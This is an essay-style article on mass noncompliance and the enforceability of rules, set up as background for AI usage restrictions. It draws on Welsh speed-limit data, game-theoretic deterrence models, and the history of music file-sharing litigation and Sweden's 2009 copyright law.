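# Mass noncompliance and the enforceability of AI usage restrictions

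## What it means for a rule to break

Mass noncompliance occurs when so many people break a rule that punishing most of them is impractical. It has weakened or undone rules on music copying, encryption exports, cannabis and phone unlocking, and it is now a problem for the companies and governments that restrict how people use artificial intelligence (AI). The number of violators is a less reliable guide to whether a rule can be enforced than it seems, but someone usually cites it to argue that the rule is unenforceable and should therefore be dropped.

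In September 2023, for example, Wales cut the default speed limit on residential and busy pedestrian streets from 30mph to 20mph. Most drivers do not keep to it, at least on the bigger roads. Transport for Wales' *Vehicle speed monitoring data*, from 38 sites on main through roads, recorded only 15.2% of vehicles at 19mph or below in summer 2025. But drivers had slowed down. Mean speed at those sites was 25.2mph, compared with 28.5mph before the change, and the share of vehicles doing 30mph or more had fallen from 36.1% to 17.3%.

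When highway authorities changed the posted limit on a set of American roads, lowering it by as much as 20mph in some places and raising it by as much as 15mph in others, drivers changed their speeds by less than 1.5mph. Violations rose where the limit fell, but only because people driving much as before were now over the limit. The new limits were close to a rule nobody heeds, since they changed almost nothing except how many people counted as offenders.

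Speeds in Wrexham, in north-east Wales, provide a rough check on whether the Welsh slowdown came from the 20mph limit or from something else. In 2025 the council put some roads back to 30mph, and five of them had monitoring equipment. Mean speed at those five sites was 29.6mph before the 20mph limit, 24.0mph in the first winter under it, 25.5mph in July 2025, and 27.9mph in September 2025, once the limit was 30mph again. This is two weeks of data from five sites, and Transport for Wales warns against generalising from it. Still, speeds fell after the limit was lowered and rose partway back after it was raised, which would be odd if drivers were ignoring it.

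The casualty figures also suggest that the limit had an effect, though less certainly. Browning (2026), in *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads*, reports provisional counts of 378 people injured on those roads between April and June 2026, down from 584 in the same months of 2023. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR explainer* recommends three years of collision data before and after the change, and notes that there are no official figures for traffic volume by speed limit. Comparing Wales with England and Scotland strengthens the evidence a little. According to Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?*, collisions on 20mph and 30mph roads fell by 22.5% in Wales between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2024, and by 4.7% in England, but rose by 1.5% in Scotland. Collisions on other Welsh roads barely changed. The limit has probably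 prevented many injuries even though most drivers exceed it.

### Compliance, deterrence and enforceability

Talk of rules "not working" tends to run three quantities together.

The *compliance rate* is the share of people who keep to the rule, or of occasions on which they do. It depends heavily on the threshold used. Welsh monitoring counts drivers as compliant at up to 24mph, and 51.5% complied by that measure in summer 2025. With a threshold of 19mph, the figure is the 15.2% above. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025) found that 43% of cars exceeded the limit on 30mph roads in 2024 and 44% on motorways, at places with no cameras, junctions or bends to slow them. NHTSA, the American federal road-safety agency, found that 68% of traffic exceeded the limit on freeways and similar roads in 2015.

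The *deterrent effect* of a rule is how much it reduces the forbidden behaviour. (Strictly, deterrence works through fear of punishment, and some people slow down for other reasons. Speed data rarely separate the two, so the term here covers both.) If a share *q* of drivers would have kept to 24mph without the rule, and a share *c* do so under it, the compliance rate is *c* and the effect is *c* − *q*. In Wales *q* was 22.6% and *c* is 51.5%. Assuming nothing else changed in the meantime, the effect is about 29 percentage points, and over two-fifths of the compliance would have happened without the rule.

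International lawyers have worked this distinction out most carefully, because treaties produce so many misleading compliance figures. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, calls a law effective when later conduct would not have happened without it, and treats compliance as a separate scale, so a rule can be high or low on each. High compliance with low effect is common. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, and whalers' reported compliance was nearly perfect (Raustiala 2000, *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*). It later emerged that the Soviet Union had been falsifying its data. Some speed limits may also combine high compliance with low effect. On Britain's ordinary single-carriageway roads, only 9% of cars exceed the 60mph limit, but the average car there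 does 51mph, so most drivers may have little wish to go faster.

The opposite combination, low compliance with a high effect, matters more here because counting violators doesn't reveal it. Meyer thinks human rights treaties may fit this description, since a government can fall short of the standard at every inspection and still behave better than it would have without the treaty. The Welsh speed limit fits too. But a useless rule can also have low compliance. Telling the two apart requires knowing how people would have behaved without the rule, and for most rules nobody has measured behavior before and after.

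*Enforceability* is whether an enforcer can detect and punish enough violations to keep the threat of punishment credible, using only the resources it is willing to commit. It depends largely on *enforcement capacity*, the number of violations the enforcer can detect and punish in a given period. If capacity stays fixed while the number of violators grows, each violator's risk of punishment falls. The rule may collapse once the number of violators passes a *tipping point*, above which everyone else would be better off breaking the rule too.

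A credible threat does not guarantee obedience, though. The *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026), a national survey of American drivers, found that 62% thought the police would catch someone driving 15mph over the limit on a freeway, yet about half had done it in the past 30 days. For driving after drinking, 63% expected the police to catch the driver, and 7% had done it. Some of the difference arises because drivers have more opportunities to speed than to drive after drinking, and because drink-driving brings heavier penalties. But drivers also judge the two acts differently. Speeding drew the least social disapproval of all the unsafe behaviours in the survey. This is a matter of *legitimacy*, the belief of the public, or of enforcers, that a rule deserves obedience. Legitimacy can sustain compliance where detection is weak, and a lack of it can reduce compliance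 even where detection is fairly good.

A rule can sometimes be enforced without anyone catching offenders. On British motorways, 44% of cars exceed the speed limit, but only 2% of articulated lorries do. The law requires lorries to carry a device that limits them to 56mph, which the Department for Transport suggests is a likely reason for the difference. On 30mph roads, where lorries can speed without reaching 56mph, 34% of articulated lorries exceed the limit.

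### Broken, repealed, lapsed, tolerated and symbolic rules

A *broken rule* is one that no longer changes much of the behaviour it forbids, whether or not it is still formally in force. The definition depends on the rule's deterrent effect rather than its compliance rate, so the Welsh 20mph limit is not broken, even though most drivers exceed it.

Repeal is a formal act that can happen to a rule whether or not it has broken. Wrexham lifted a speed limit that was still keeping traffic about 4mph slower than before. Many broken rules stay in the statute book for decades because no legislator gains anything by removing them.

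*Desuetude* is the lapse of a law through long disuse, and only some legal systems recognise it. English law does not. In 1818 Abraham Thornton, accused of murder, claimed the medieval right to trial by battle. The judges found that the right still stood, and Parliament had to abolish it the following year. West Virginia's highest court does accept a form of desuetude. It held in 1992 that a criminal statute can become void if it forbids something not wrong in itself, people have broken it openly and pervasively for a long time, and the authorities have conspicuously declined to enforce it. Mass noncompliance alone is therefore not enough there. Where the law does not recognise desuetude, a widely broken rule remains law, and prosecutors can start enforcing it again.

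In a *tolerated violation*, the enforcer ignores small breaches and acts on larger ones. Police in Wales currently take no action against drivers below 26mph. American drivers assume a wider margin. *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues, 2026), which drew on eight focus groups and a survey of more than 16,000 people, found that drivers typically expect enforcement to begin 10 to 12mph over the limit. They mostly consider the limits themselves appropriate. Three in ten agree that "no one actually drives the speed limit", according to the American motoring association AAA (2026). In effect, drivers may be obeying a second rule, the posted limit plus a margin. On Britain's 30mph roads, 43% of cars exceed the limit but only 4% exceed it by more than 10mph, so the 43% figure alone would make a tolerated violation look like a broken rule.

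Lastly, legislatures keep some rules for symbolic reasons, to put disapproval on record. Adultery was a crime in New York from 1907 until 2024, but prosecutors hardly ever charged anyone with it. A deterrent effect near zero is a serious problem for a rule whose whole purpose is to prevent an injury, but it matters little to defenders of a symbolic law, who never expected arrests.

### What happens when violators outnumber enforcers

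Mass noncompliance has four common outcomes, and they can occur together.

The rule may persist but require more enforcement, as has happened with speeding in Britain. The authorities in England and Wales issued 2.52 million fixed penalty notices for speeding in 2022, 69% more than in 2011, and 1.84 million drivers across the UK took a speed awareness course in 2024, more than double the 2011 number. Road Safety GB's *Number of drivers given points for speeding at its highest* (2026) reports that 939,519 drivers received penalty points for speeding off the motorways in 2025, up from 678,367 in 2022. Most offenders presumably still go unpunished, since 61% of drivers in a survey by the charity IAM RoadSmart admitted to breaking a 30mph limit in the past year. Meanwhile, the share of cars exceeding 30mph limits fell from 51% in 2018 to 43% in 2024. The penalties may have contributed to this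 drop, but there are other possible explanations.

Enforcement may become selective when enforcers cannot punish everyone who breaks a rule. Targeting the worst offences or the most dangerous places is sensible and fairly popular. Steinbach and colleagues found that nearly three in four drivers favoured automated enforcement where speed-related crashes are likely, while in Zhang and Steinbach's survey only 47% backed cameras that ticket anyone more than 10mph over the limit on residential streets. Choosing by person is dangerous because where nearly every driver speeds, an officer can lawfully stop nearly any of them for reasons that may have nothing to do with speed.

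Enforcement may move to intermediaries. The state then looks for a *control point* instead of pursuing millions of people. A control point is a firm, device or service through which the forbidden activity must pass, and where someone can stop it. The lorry speed limiter, for example, replaces a very large number of roadside decisions with far fewer checks on vehicles and the firms that run them. Cars could carry a similar device, but drivers are wary of it. In the American surveys, 72% would require a limiter for people convicted of serious speeding, but support for having one in the driver's own car fell from more than half to about a quarter as the device became harder to override.

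The state may also retreat by relaxing the rule. *Declining compliance with 20mph limits in Wales* (Clark, 2026) records that Wrexham restored 30mph limits on 52 sections of road. The United States retreated on a larger scale in 1987, when Congress let states raise the national 55mph limit, imposed in the 1970s, on rural interstate highways. Thirty-eight states did so immediately. A retreat shows that a rule had become too burdensome or too unpopular to keep, but not that it had stopped working.

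Wales has had several of these outcomes at once. The national speed limit is still in force, but the police do not act against drivers who exceed it by less than a certain margin, and one council has withdrawn it from some of its roads.

### Whom the AI rules bind

Restrictions on AI differ in whom they bind, and so in how many people are in a position to break them.

A *hosted model* is an AI model that runs on servers its provider controls and that users reach over the internet, as they do with OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider is a control point. It can refuse a request or close the user's account, and a legislature can place duties on it directly.

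An *acceptable-use policy* is a provider's list of forbidden uses. It binds users by contract, because they accept it when they sign up. A person who only receives a forged image someone else generated has not agreed to the policy.

An *open-weight model* is a model whose trained parameters are public. These parameters are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and anyone with suitable hardware can use them to run and alter the model. Ordinary law still applies to those users, but their requests do not have to pass through the developer's servers, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

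The developer can attach a *licence*, which grants permission to copy and use the model on stated conditions. Some licences include a *behavioural-use clause*, which forbids particular uses of the model, whoever holds the copy. The licence binds those who take the model under it, but its terms are harder to enforce against the fifth person in a chain of modified copies.

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps), above which legal duties apply. These duties fall on the developer that trains the model, not on its users. If legislators set the threshold high, only a few firms can afford to reach it, and a regulator can identify them all.

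## How large numbers of violators weaken enforcement

The standard explanation of why mass noncompliance weakens a rule starts from the *expected penalty*, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. Someone with a 10% chance of paying a £50 fine faces an expected penalty of £5. They will break the rule if doing so is worth more than £5 to them and they have no scruples about it.

If enforcers can punish at most *C* violators and there are *V* violators, each violator's chance of punishment is at most *C/V* (or 100%, if *V* is less than *C*). If the penalty is *S*, the expected penalty is at most *S* × *C/V*, which falls as *V* grows. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, a report on crime control for the US Department of Justice, calls this "enforcement swamping" and compares offenders to prey animals that find safety in numbers.

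### A worked example

In a drastically simplified example, 100 people each gain 10 from breaking a rule. The penalty is 50, and the enforcer can punish 10 people per period. Everyone knows these figures and cares about nothing else.

| Violators | Chance of punishment | Expected penalty | Expected penalty if capacity is 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 25 | 40% | 20 | 42 |
| 50 | 20% | 10 | 21 |
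| 80 | 12.5% | 6.3 | 13.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 5 | 10.5 |

Violators gain more than they expect to lose when the expected penalty is below 10, which happens once there are more than 50 violators. In general, the threshold is *C* × *S* / *g* violators, where *g* is the gain from a violation. In this example, it is 10 × 50 / 10 = 50.

If nobody is breaking the rule, the first person to try it faces certain punishment and ends up 40 worse off. If everybody is breaking it, a person who stops gives up a gain of 10 to avoid an expected penalty of 5. Both situations are stable, with the same people, penalty and enforcer, because nobody can do better by changing their behaviour alone. Game theorists call such situations Nash equilibria. Widespread violation therefore does not prove that the enforcer is too weak to uphold the rule, since the same enforcer might have had no trouble if most people had been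 obeying to begin with.

Suppose capacity rises to 21. Even with all 100 people violating, the expected penalty is 10.5, so some of them stop. That raises the risk for the rest, and more stop until nobody is violating. The enforcer needs the extra capacity only briefly. Afterwards, the original capacity of 10 is enough unless more than 50 people go back to violating at once. Kleiman (2009), in *When Brute Force Fails*, a book with the same title as the earlier report, gives the example of a police presence that is too small to stop a riot but ample once the riot is over.

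If the population grows to 10,000 and capacity stays at 10 punishments per period, the tipping point is still 50 violators, but that is now 0.5% of the population instead of half. If everyone were violating the rule, restoring compliance would take more than 2,000 punishments per period. In theory, a legislature could instead raise the penalty from 50 to more than 10,000. This is one reason a rule that works against a few dozen firms may fail against millions of consumers, even if the consumers are just as honest.

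### Automatic detection and trivial penalties

Crowding occurs only if each violation uses up some of the enforcer's limited capacity. Suppose a system automatically detects and punishes 30% of violations, however many there are. In the example above, the expected penalty per violator is then 15 whether there is one violator or 10,000, so there is no tipping point. Speed cameras come close to this, as does the automated screening that providers of hosted AI models can apply to every request. But if a human has to review each case or hear each appeal, capacity is again limited at that stage.

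Automatic detection also has to change what people expect. The review *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes* describes a survey in which 61% of people in cities with red-light cameras thought that someone who ran a red light there was likely to get a ticket, compared with 46% in cities without cameras. That difference is fairly modest given that cameras can operate continuously, though people in the camera cities were also more than twice as likely to know someone who had received such a ticket.

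Even when violators are sure to be caught, a trivial penalty won't deter them. If breaking a rule gains people 10 and the penalty is 5, they will break it even if the enforcer catches them every time. A small penalty may even be worse than none. *A Fine is a Price*, a well-known paper, suggests that attaching sanctions to an act can undermine people's moral reasons for avoiding it (cited in Tyler 2024, *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review of research on how the perceived risk of punishment affects behaviour).

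### Concentrating enforcement

An enforcer that cannot afford more capacity may still be able to end mass violation by changing the order in which it punishes people. Kleiman gives the example of 1,000 commuters who can either pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 ticket in a car park meant for shoppers. One ticket-writer can issue 100 tickets a day. If every commuter parks illegally, the expected fine is only $3, so they continue. Four ticket-writers would raise the expected fine to $12 and make legal parking cheaper, but the authority in the example can pay for only one.

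Kleiman proposes that the ticket-writer start at the front of the car park every day. The drivers of the first 100 cars are then certain to get a ticket, so they begin to park elsewhere. As they leave, the ticket-writer reaches cars further back, and the area of certain punishment grows until it covers the whole car park. Handing out the same 100 tickets at random would leave every driver's risk at 10% and would not change their behaviour. Starting with the lowest number plates would work as well in theory, but it would be hard to justify to the drivers who had them.

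Kleiman and Beau Kilmer developed the idea formally in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), using game theory and computer simulations with random inputs. In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, written for the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Kleiman reduced it to a game with two players, Al and Bob. Obeying the rule costs each of them $10, the penalty is $15, and the enforcer can punish only one person per round. If both violate, each has an even chance of punishment, so the expected penalty is $7.50, which is less than the cost of obeying. Al moves first and can work out that if he violates, Bob will too. Both therefore violate, and the enforcer punishes one of them every round.

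The enforcer then announces that if both violate, it will punish Al. Al obeys, because he would otherwise lose $15 for certain. Bob is now the only possible violator, so he obeys too. Violations fall from two to none and punishments from one to none, without any increase in capacity. In theory the enforcer can rank any number of people this way, since nobody wants to be the highest-ranked violator.

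This works only if people know about the list, which is why Kleiman emphasizes warnings. If 90% of the commuters believed a warning and parked legally, one ticket-writer could ticket all the rest. But if an enforcer threatens more than it can deliver, people will be less likely to believe its next warning.

Kleiman admits that coordinated violation could overwhelm the single ticket-writer again. If all 1,000 commuters agreed to park illegally on the same day, 900 of them would get away with it. He thinks this is unlikely because offenders rarely coordinate this way. This assumption seems less safe when people use software to break a rule, since one person can publish a tool that thousands of others start using the same day.

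Results in practice have been mixed. Kleiman's main example was HOPE, a probation programme in Hawaii that punished violations quickly and predictably. *"Swift and Certain" Sanctions in Probation Are Highly Effective* (2012), published by the US Department of Justice's research agency, the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), publicised a favourable early evaluation. The article now carries a notice that a later evaluation at four sites found no advantage over conventional probation, and NIJ rates the programme "No Effects". This is evidence against the practical advice more than against the arithmetic, because probation officers supervise a known group of people, and officers at those four sites may never have faced more violations than they could handle.

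### Crime waves and lesser offences

In *Preventing crime waves*, Bond and Hagerty (2009) consider what happens when people can choose between a lesser and a more serious offence. They start from the fact that enforcers cannot hire staff at short notice. For example, a tax inspector may intend to audit every return with deductions above $100,000 but be unable to in a year when unusually many people claim that much.

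Bond and Hagerty's basic model has two potential offenders and an enforcer that can investigate only one of them, and picks whoever appears, on imperfect evidence, to have behaved worse. If the lesser and the serious offence both carry the maximum penalty, then under some conditions it is stable for both people to obey and also stable for both to commit the serious offence. Bond and Hagerty call the second situation a crime wave and find, surprisingly, that reducing the penalty for the lesser offence can end it.

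Suppose, in an invented example, that two people can each commit a serious offence worth 60 to them or a lesser one worth 30, and that the penalty for either is 100. If both commit the serious offence, each has a 50% chance of investigation and gains 10 on average. Switching to the lesser offence would cut a person's chance of investigation to, say, 30%, but they would only break even, so neither switches. If the penalty for the lesser offence is reduced to 65, switching yields an average gain of 10.5, so one of them switches. The other now looks worse by comparison and has a 70% chance of investigation, which turns their average gain of 10 into an average loss of 10. If both commit the lesser offence, each has a 50% chance of losing 65, which outweighs the gain of 30. Both therefore end up obeying the law, and the lighter penalty deters the serious offence even though nobody ends up committing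 the lesser one.

The advice can be wrong when there is no crime wave, because a lighter penalty may then tempt people who would otherwise have obeyed. So the model gives some support for being lenient about small breaches, as the Welsh police are with drivers below 26mph, but mainly where serious violation is already common.

Bond and Hagerty also find that extra capacity can increase serious crime. If most people are committing the lesser offence, adding investigators raises their risk more than it raises the risk for someone who moves up to the serious offence, who was already likely to attract attention. The extra risk from moving up therefore shrinks. Better information about whom to investigate does not have this drawback in their low-crime case, so it may be a safer way to spend the money.

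### When other people stop helping

In these models, only the enforcer detects violations. Real enforcers depend heavily on reports from business partners, neighbours and witnesses, who may be breaking the rule themselves. Acemoglu and Jackson (2014) model enforcement that relies on such reports in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*.

Each person in the model chooses how far to go in some harmful behaviour, such as tax evasion, and then deals with a randomly chosen partner. People want to follow their own preferences but also to behave similarly to their partner, and everyone suffers from the harm that others cause. The law sets an upper limit on the behaviour. The authorities detect some violations themselves and rely on partners to report the rest. A partner will report a violator only if the partner is obeying the law, because a report exposes both to investigation.

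If the authorities detect a share *η* of violations unaided, and a share *v* of people break the law, a violator's chance of detection is *η* + (1 − *η*)(1 − *v*). Suppose *η* is 10%. A violator's chance of detection is 82% when 20% of people break the law, but only 19% when 90% do, even though the authorities make the same effort. Widespread violation can therefore sustain itself even when the number of violators doesn't strain enforcement capacity. This effect depends on the share of people who break the law, so it can happen as easily in a small town as in a large country.

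In this model, tightening the law usually makes those who still obey behave better, but it also leads more people to stop obeying, so average behaviour can get worse. Heavier fines reduce the number of violators, but those who remain break the law by a wider margin because they have the strongest taste for the behaviour and adjust to one another.

Acemoglu and Jackson then model interactions between successive generations. If the government suddenly imposes a limit far below what people are used to, the older generation won't report the younger one for behaving much as they do themselves. Everyone in the first generation under the new law breaks it, and some violation persists indefinitely. If the government reaches the same limit in small steps, each generation would rather obey than risk punishment, and the norm shifts with the law. In the model, this leads to full compliance.

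They prove this only under fairly special conditions. People must care a great deal about matching their partners, the authorities must detect few violations by themselves, and each generation must look only to the one before it. The historical examples are only suggestive. Louis XIII banned duelling in France in 1626, and he and Louis XIV had officers executed for it, yet French officers fought an estimated 10,000 duels in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign. Participants and witnesses had little wish to report them. In an article for the economics site VoxEU, Acemoglu and Jackson contrast this with smoking bans, which spread gradually from restaurants and cinemas to offices and changed norms as they spread. But they also accept that a government can change norms by enforcing a law vigorously enough, citing American civil rights legislation. The Welsh 20mph limit slowed traffic without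 any gradual tightening, but it is a weak test because police and cameras can detect speeding without anyone reporting it.

A very strict law may also weaken the enforcement of other laws. If it turns most people in a neighbourhood into offenders, they may be reluctant to call the police about burglary or gangs as well. Acemoglu and Jackson therefore suggest decriminalising common behaviour that does little harm, so that more people can safely cooperate with the police on serious crime.

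Governments can also become less willing to enforce a law. Huckfeldt's *Noncompliance and the limits of coercion* (1989) models unpopular laws with two equations, one for violation and one for the state's response. *N* is the share of people breaking the law, *L* is the share who would ever consider it, and *P* is the resources spent on enforcement. New violators appear at a rate *aN*(*L* − *N*), because people copy those already violating, and existing ones stop at a rate *bPN*. The constant *a* represents how profitable violation is, and *b* represents how effective enforcement is. If *P* stayed the same, violation would settle at *L* − *bP/a*, or disappear if *P* were large enough.

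But in the model *P* changes. As violations rise, the state spends more on enforcement until it reaches a saturation point, after which further violations make it retreat. Huckfeldt expects democracies to reach that point sooner, especially over laws the government can survive without. He also argues that aggressive short-term crackdowns are likely to fail and leave the state more vulnerable to mass noncompliance. If he is right, *C* may start to fall just when *V* is at its highest.

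### How well the models match behaviour

In the worked example, either everybody obeys or nobody does. Compliance with real rules is often partial, as with the 51.5% of Welsh drivers who keep to 24mph. One reason is that people gain different amounts from breaking a rule. Kleiman notes that these differences make the shift from high to low violation rates gradual.

This weakens the idea of a tipping point but doesn't necessarily remove it. Suppose the gains of the 100 people are spread evenly between 0 and 20, instead of all being 10, with the penalty still at 50. If the enforcer can punish 5 people per period, widespread violation settles at about 85 violators. With a capacity of 8 it settles at about 72, and with 9 at about 66. Just above 10, no stable level of widespread violation remains, and the number drops from about 50 to zero. An enforcer adding capacity would therefore see violations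 fall slowly and then suddenly collapse. With other patterns of gains, the sudden drop can shrink or disappear, and nobody is likely to know the pattern for a real rule in advance.

A more basic problem is that people may not respond much to the odds. Tyler reports that deterrence often has a statistically significant effect, but usually a weak one. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use. That figure comes from comparing individuals, so it doesn't directly measure what would happen if the risk rose for everyone. Still, it is hard to reconcile with a model in which people only weigh expected gains against expected losses. Tyler concludes that legitimacy influences behaviour more than deterrence does, a position he has argued for throughout his career.

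The research he reviews also suggests that the likelihood of punishment matters most, followed by its speed and then its severity, so very heavy penalties are a poor substitute for catching people. A likelihood below roughly 30% may do little or nothing to deter people. If so, the rule in the original example would start to fail once there are more than 33 violators, when the chance of punishment falls below 30%, well before the calculated tipping point of 50. This supports Kleiman's case for concentrating enforcement, since an enforcer can push the risk above the threshold for a few people or places even if it can't do so for everyone. But Tyler considers deterrence less effective against widespread violation of minor rules, and when people can easily hide what they are doing.

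People also respond to the risk they perceive, which can differ from the real one for some time. Tyler cites research from 1982 in which a publicised crackdown on drink-driving reduced the offence until drivers realised that their chance of getting caught was still low. Swedish file sharing followed a similar course after a new enforcement law in 2009. In *Residual Deterrence*, Dilmé and Garrett (2017) study why deterrence can outlast enforcement and then fade. They cite bakeries that cut their mark-ups after price-fixing prosecutions, and paper mills that broke water pollution rules less often after the authorities fined nearby mills.

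Their explanation is that starting to enforce a rule is expensive. A regulator has to hire specialists, buy equipment and learn how an industry works. Once it has done so, it has a reason to keep inspecting for a while even if few firms are offending, to avoid paying again later. A conviction shows firms that the regulator is active, and they sensibly behave better. As time passes without another conviction, they become less sure that anyone is still inspecting, and offending returns to its old level.

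Offenders might instead overreact to recent news. During the First World War, executions of deserters seem to have slightly reduced desertion among English soldiers, although an execution did not make the next deserter any more likely to be shot. Dilmé and Garrett think police records could help separate the two explanations. If a crackdown works only by frightening people, arrests should fall along with crime. In a six-month crackdown in the Georgetown area, arrests and fines rose sharply while crime fell modestly, so the police had become more active. A month after the crackdown ended, residents still thought the risk of getting caught was higher.

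In the model, higher start-up costs make the effect of each conviction last longer, but they also raise the level to which offending returns. If the regulator inspects often enough, higher start-up costs increase offending overall. Long after-effects from a crackdown may therefore be a sign that the regulator finds it hard to start the next one.

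## File sharing: millions of violators and no central server

In spring 2003, about 35 million American adults were downloading music files, and there were few licensed services to download them from. The record companies could not have sued more than a tiny fraction of them for copyright infringement, and at first they sued none. They sued the companies that ran the file-sharing networks instead, and programmers responded by designing networks that could run without a company's server.

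### How the control point disappeared

Napster, which launched in June 1999, made copying easy for people with no technical knowledge. The program sent a list of the songs on each user's computer to a central index. Users searched the index for a song and then copied the file directly from another user's computer. Napster's servers never held the music, but nobody could find a song without them, which made the company a control point. Record labels sued Napster in December 1999, and the courts held it liable for its users' copying, partly because its server helped them locate and transfer files. Napster closed the network in July 2001.

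*How Long Does It Take for Copyright Law to Catch Up*, Rosenblatt and Singer's 2026 study of six music formats, describes how later networks got around that ruling. Kazaa, Grokster and others spread the index across users' machines. Searching became less efficient, but the companies no longer held a list of who was sharing what. Some also moved out of easy reach of American courts. Kazaa's owner, for example, registered in the Pacific island nation of Vanuatu.

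These companies still distributed the software and profited from it, so they remained a partial point of control. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that a company is liable if it intentionally encourages its users to infringe copyright for its own gain. Most of the networks that received warning letters from the industry then closed. LimeWire kept operating until a judge ordered it to shut down in 2010, and it later agreed to pay the labels $105 million. Another network, iMesh, settled a lawsuit and rebuilt its system to recognise copyrighted songs, block them and offer paid versions for 99 cents. It was never very popular, presumably because people could get the songs free elsewhere.

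BitTorrent, released in 2001, depended even less on any company. It splits a file into pieces, and everyone downloading the file also uploads the pieces they already have. On earlier networks, people had to queue for popular files. With BitTorrent, as Adermon and Liang (2010), in *Piracy, Music and Movies*, explain, a download gets faster as more people want the file. Extra users therefore increased what each person gained, as well as reducing everyone's risk of punishment. (The method works for any large file, including the weights of an AI model.)

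People still needed a website to find files, and the largest was The Pirate Bay, based in Sweden. Police seized its servers in 2006 and a court convicted four of its operators in April 2009, but the site stayed online. Later changes to BitTorrent removed central servers and made users harder to identify.

### Suing individuals in the United States

The recording industry had avoided suing Napster's users because it feared a public relations disaster. It changed its mind once the newer networks proved hard to shut down (Bachmann, 2007, *Lesson Spurned*). In September 2003 its trade group, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), sued 261 people, mainly to get publicity and frighten other file sharers. It also offered an amnesty to people who came forward, deleted their files and promised to stop.

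The RIAA chose to sue people who were distributing at least 1,000 songs. The law allowed damages of up to $150,000 per violation. By spring 2004, according to Law Journal Newsletters, the RIAA had filed 2,454 suits and settled 437 of them for about $3,000 each. The number of defendants eventually passed 30,000, according to *Face the Music*, which cites a 2008 report in *Wired*.

If all 2,454 defendants had paid $3,000, the expected penalty for each of the 35 million downloaders would have been about 21 cents. That may be too low, since the 35 million include some people who downloaded legally. IP-Watch's *Both Sides Claim Victory in US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation* (2008) reports an estimate by the market research firm NPD that 6.9 million households used these networks for music in April 2003. The expected penalty would then still have been only about a dollar per household.

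Many people reacted anyway. In *The impact of recording industry suits against music file swappers*, Rainie, Madden and colleagues (2004) reported that the share of adult American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% at the end of the year, according to surveys by the Pew Internet & American Life Project. They acknowledged that some people may just have become less willing to admit downloading. But they also had data from comScore, which monitors the programs running on the computers of a large panel of volunteers. Between November 2002 and November 2003, the number of people running Kazaa fell by 15%, and the number running Grokster fell by 59%. Kazaa was much bigger, so the real decline was probably substantial but smaller than the surveys suggest.

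Downloading later partly recovered. In Pew Research Center's *14% of Internet users say they no longer download music files*, a follow-up survey from early 2004, the share of downloaders was back up to 18%. A third of the people who had given up downloading said the lawsuits were the reason. Kazaa was still losing users, but BitTorrent and some other small networks were gaining them, so part of Kazaa's decline may have been people switching networks.

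The people who stopped sharing had little effect on what others could find. Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity*, tracked 2,056 Kazaa users, drawn from the 6,000 most active, without relying on self-reports. Sharing fell after the legal threats, but a wide selection of music remained available. This is compatible with Pew's figures, because a song stays on a network as long as somebody is sharing it, so losing half of the sharers removes far less than half of the songs.

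Bachmann compared Pew's surveys from 2003 with one from early 2005 and concluded that the lawsuits' effect on music downloading was slowly wearing off. The suits had barely affected file sharing in general, and he infers that people kept swapping films and software, which the RIAA was not suing over. The RIAA may also have undermined its own threat by announcing that only major offenders risked being sued. Adermon and Liang cite two studies of a rise in sharing after that announcement. The RIAA could not sue enough people to concentrate enforcement in the way Kleiman proposes, and the announcement mostly reassured casual downloaders.

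By March 2007, NPD's estimate of the number of file-sharing households had risen from 6.9 million to 7.8 million. EFF, an American digital-rights group, argued that file sharing had kept growing despite the lawsuits. The RIAA called the increase modest and noted that the number of homes with broadband had more than doubled. The lawsuits did not reduce the number of violators in the long run, but they may have kept it from growing as fast as broadband did. Without a comparable country where nobody was suing file sharers, it is hard to say how much of the gap between the two growth rates was due to the lawsuits.

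### Sweden's 2009 law

Sweden comes closer to providing such a comparison. On 1 April 2009 it brought in a law, based on a European Union directive, that let courts order an internet provider to identify the customer behind an internet address if a copyright holder showed evidence of infringement from that address. Courts would do this only for people who had uploaded copyrighted material or downloaded a great deal of it. But the law exposed most BitTorrent users to lawsuits, because they upload while they download, the same design that made the network hard to shut down.

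Swedish internet traffic fell by about 40% overnight. Adermon and Liang compared traffic and sales in Sweden with those in Norway and Finland, which had no such reform at the time. They estimated the law's effect in each quarter of 2009 as follows.

| | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet traffic | −22.5% | −14.3% | −1.5%* |
| CDs and other physical music sales | +31.2% | +22.7% | +9.0%* |
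| Digital music sales | +22.5%* | +83.3% | +99.9% |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Over the first six months, traffic was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been, physical music sales were 27% higher and digital sales were 48% higher. The digital market was still small, at about a fifth of the value of the physical one. Sales of cinema tickets and DVDs did not change significantly over the same period. Adermon and Liang assume from German data that piracy made up half of all traffic, which would mean that piracy fell by about 37%.

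The law achieved this without punishing anyone. Five audiobook publishers asked for a customer's identity on the day it took effect, and film companies and the music industry made requests later in the year. All the cases were still under appeal when Adermon and Liang wrote, and no provider had handed over a name. Three large providers had said they would destroy the records linking customers to IP addresses. In June the Pirate Party, which campaigned against such laws, won 7% of the Swedish vote for the European Parliament. Adermon and Liang suggest that people gradually realised they were unlikely to be caught and went back to sharing. Convictions, of which there were none, might have sustained the fear, as in the model of residual deterrence.

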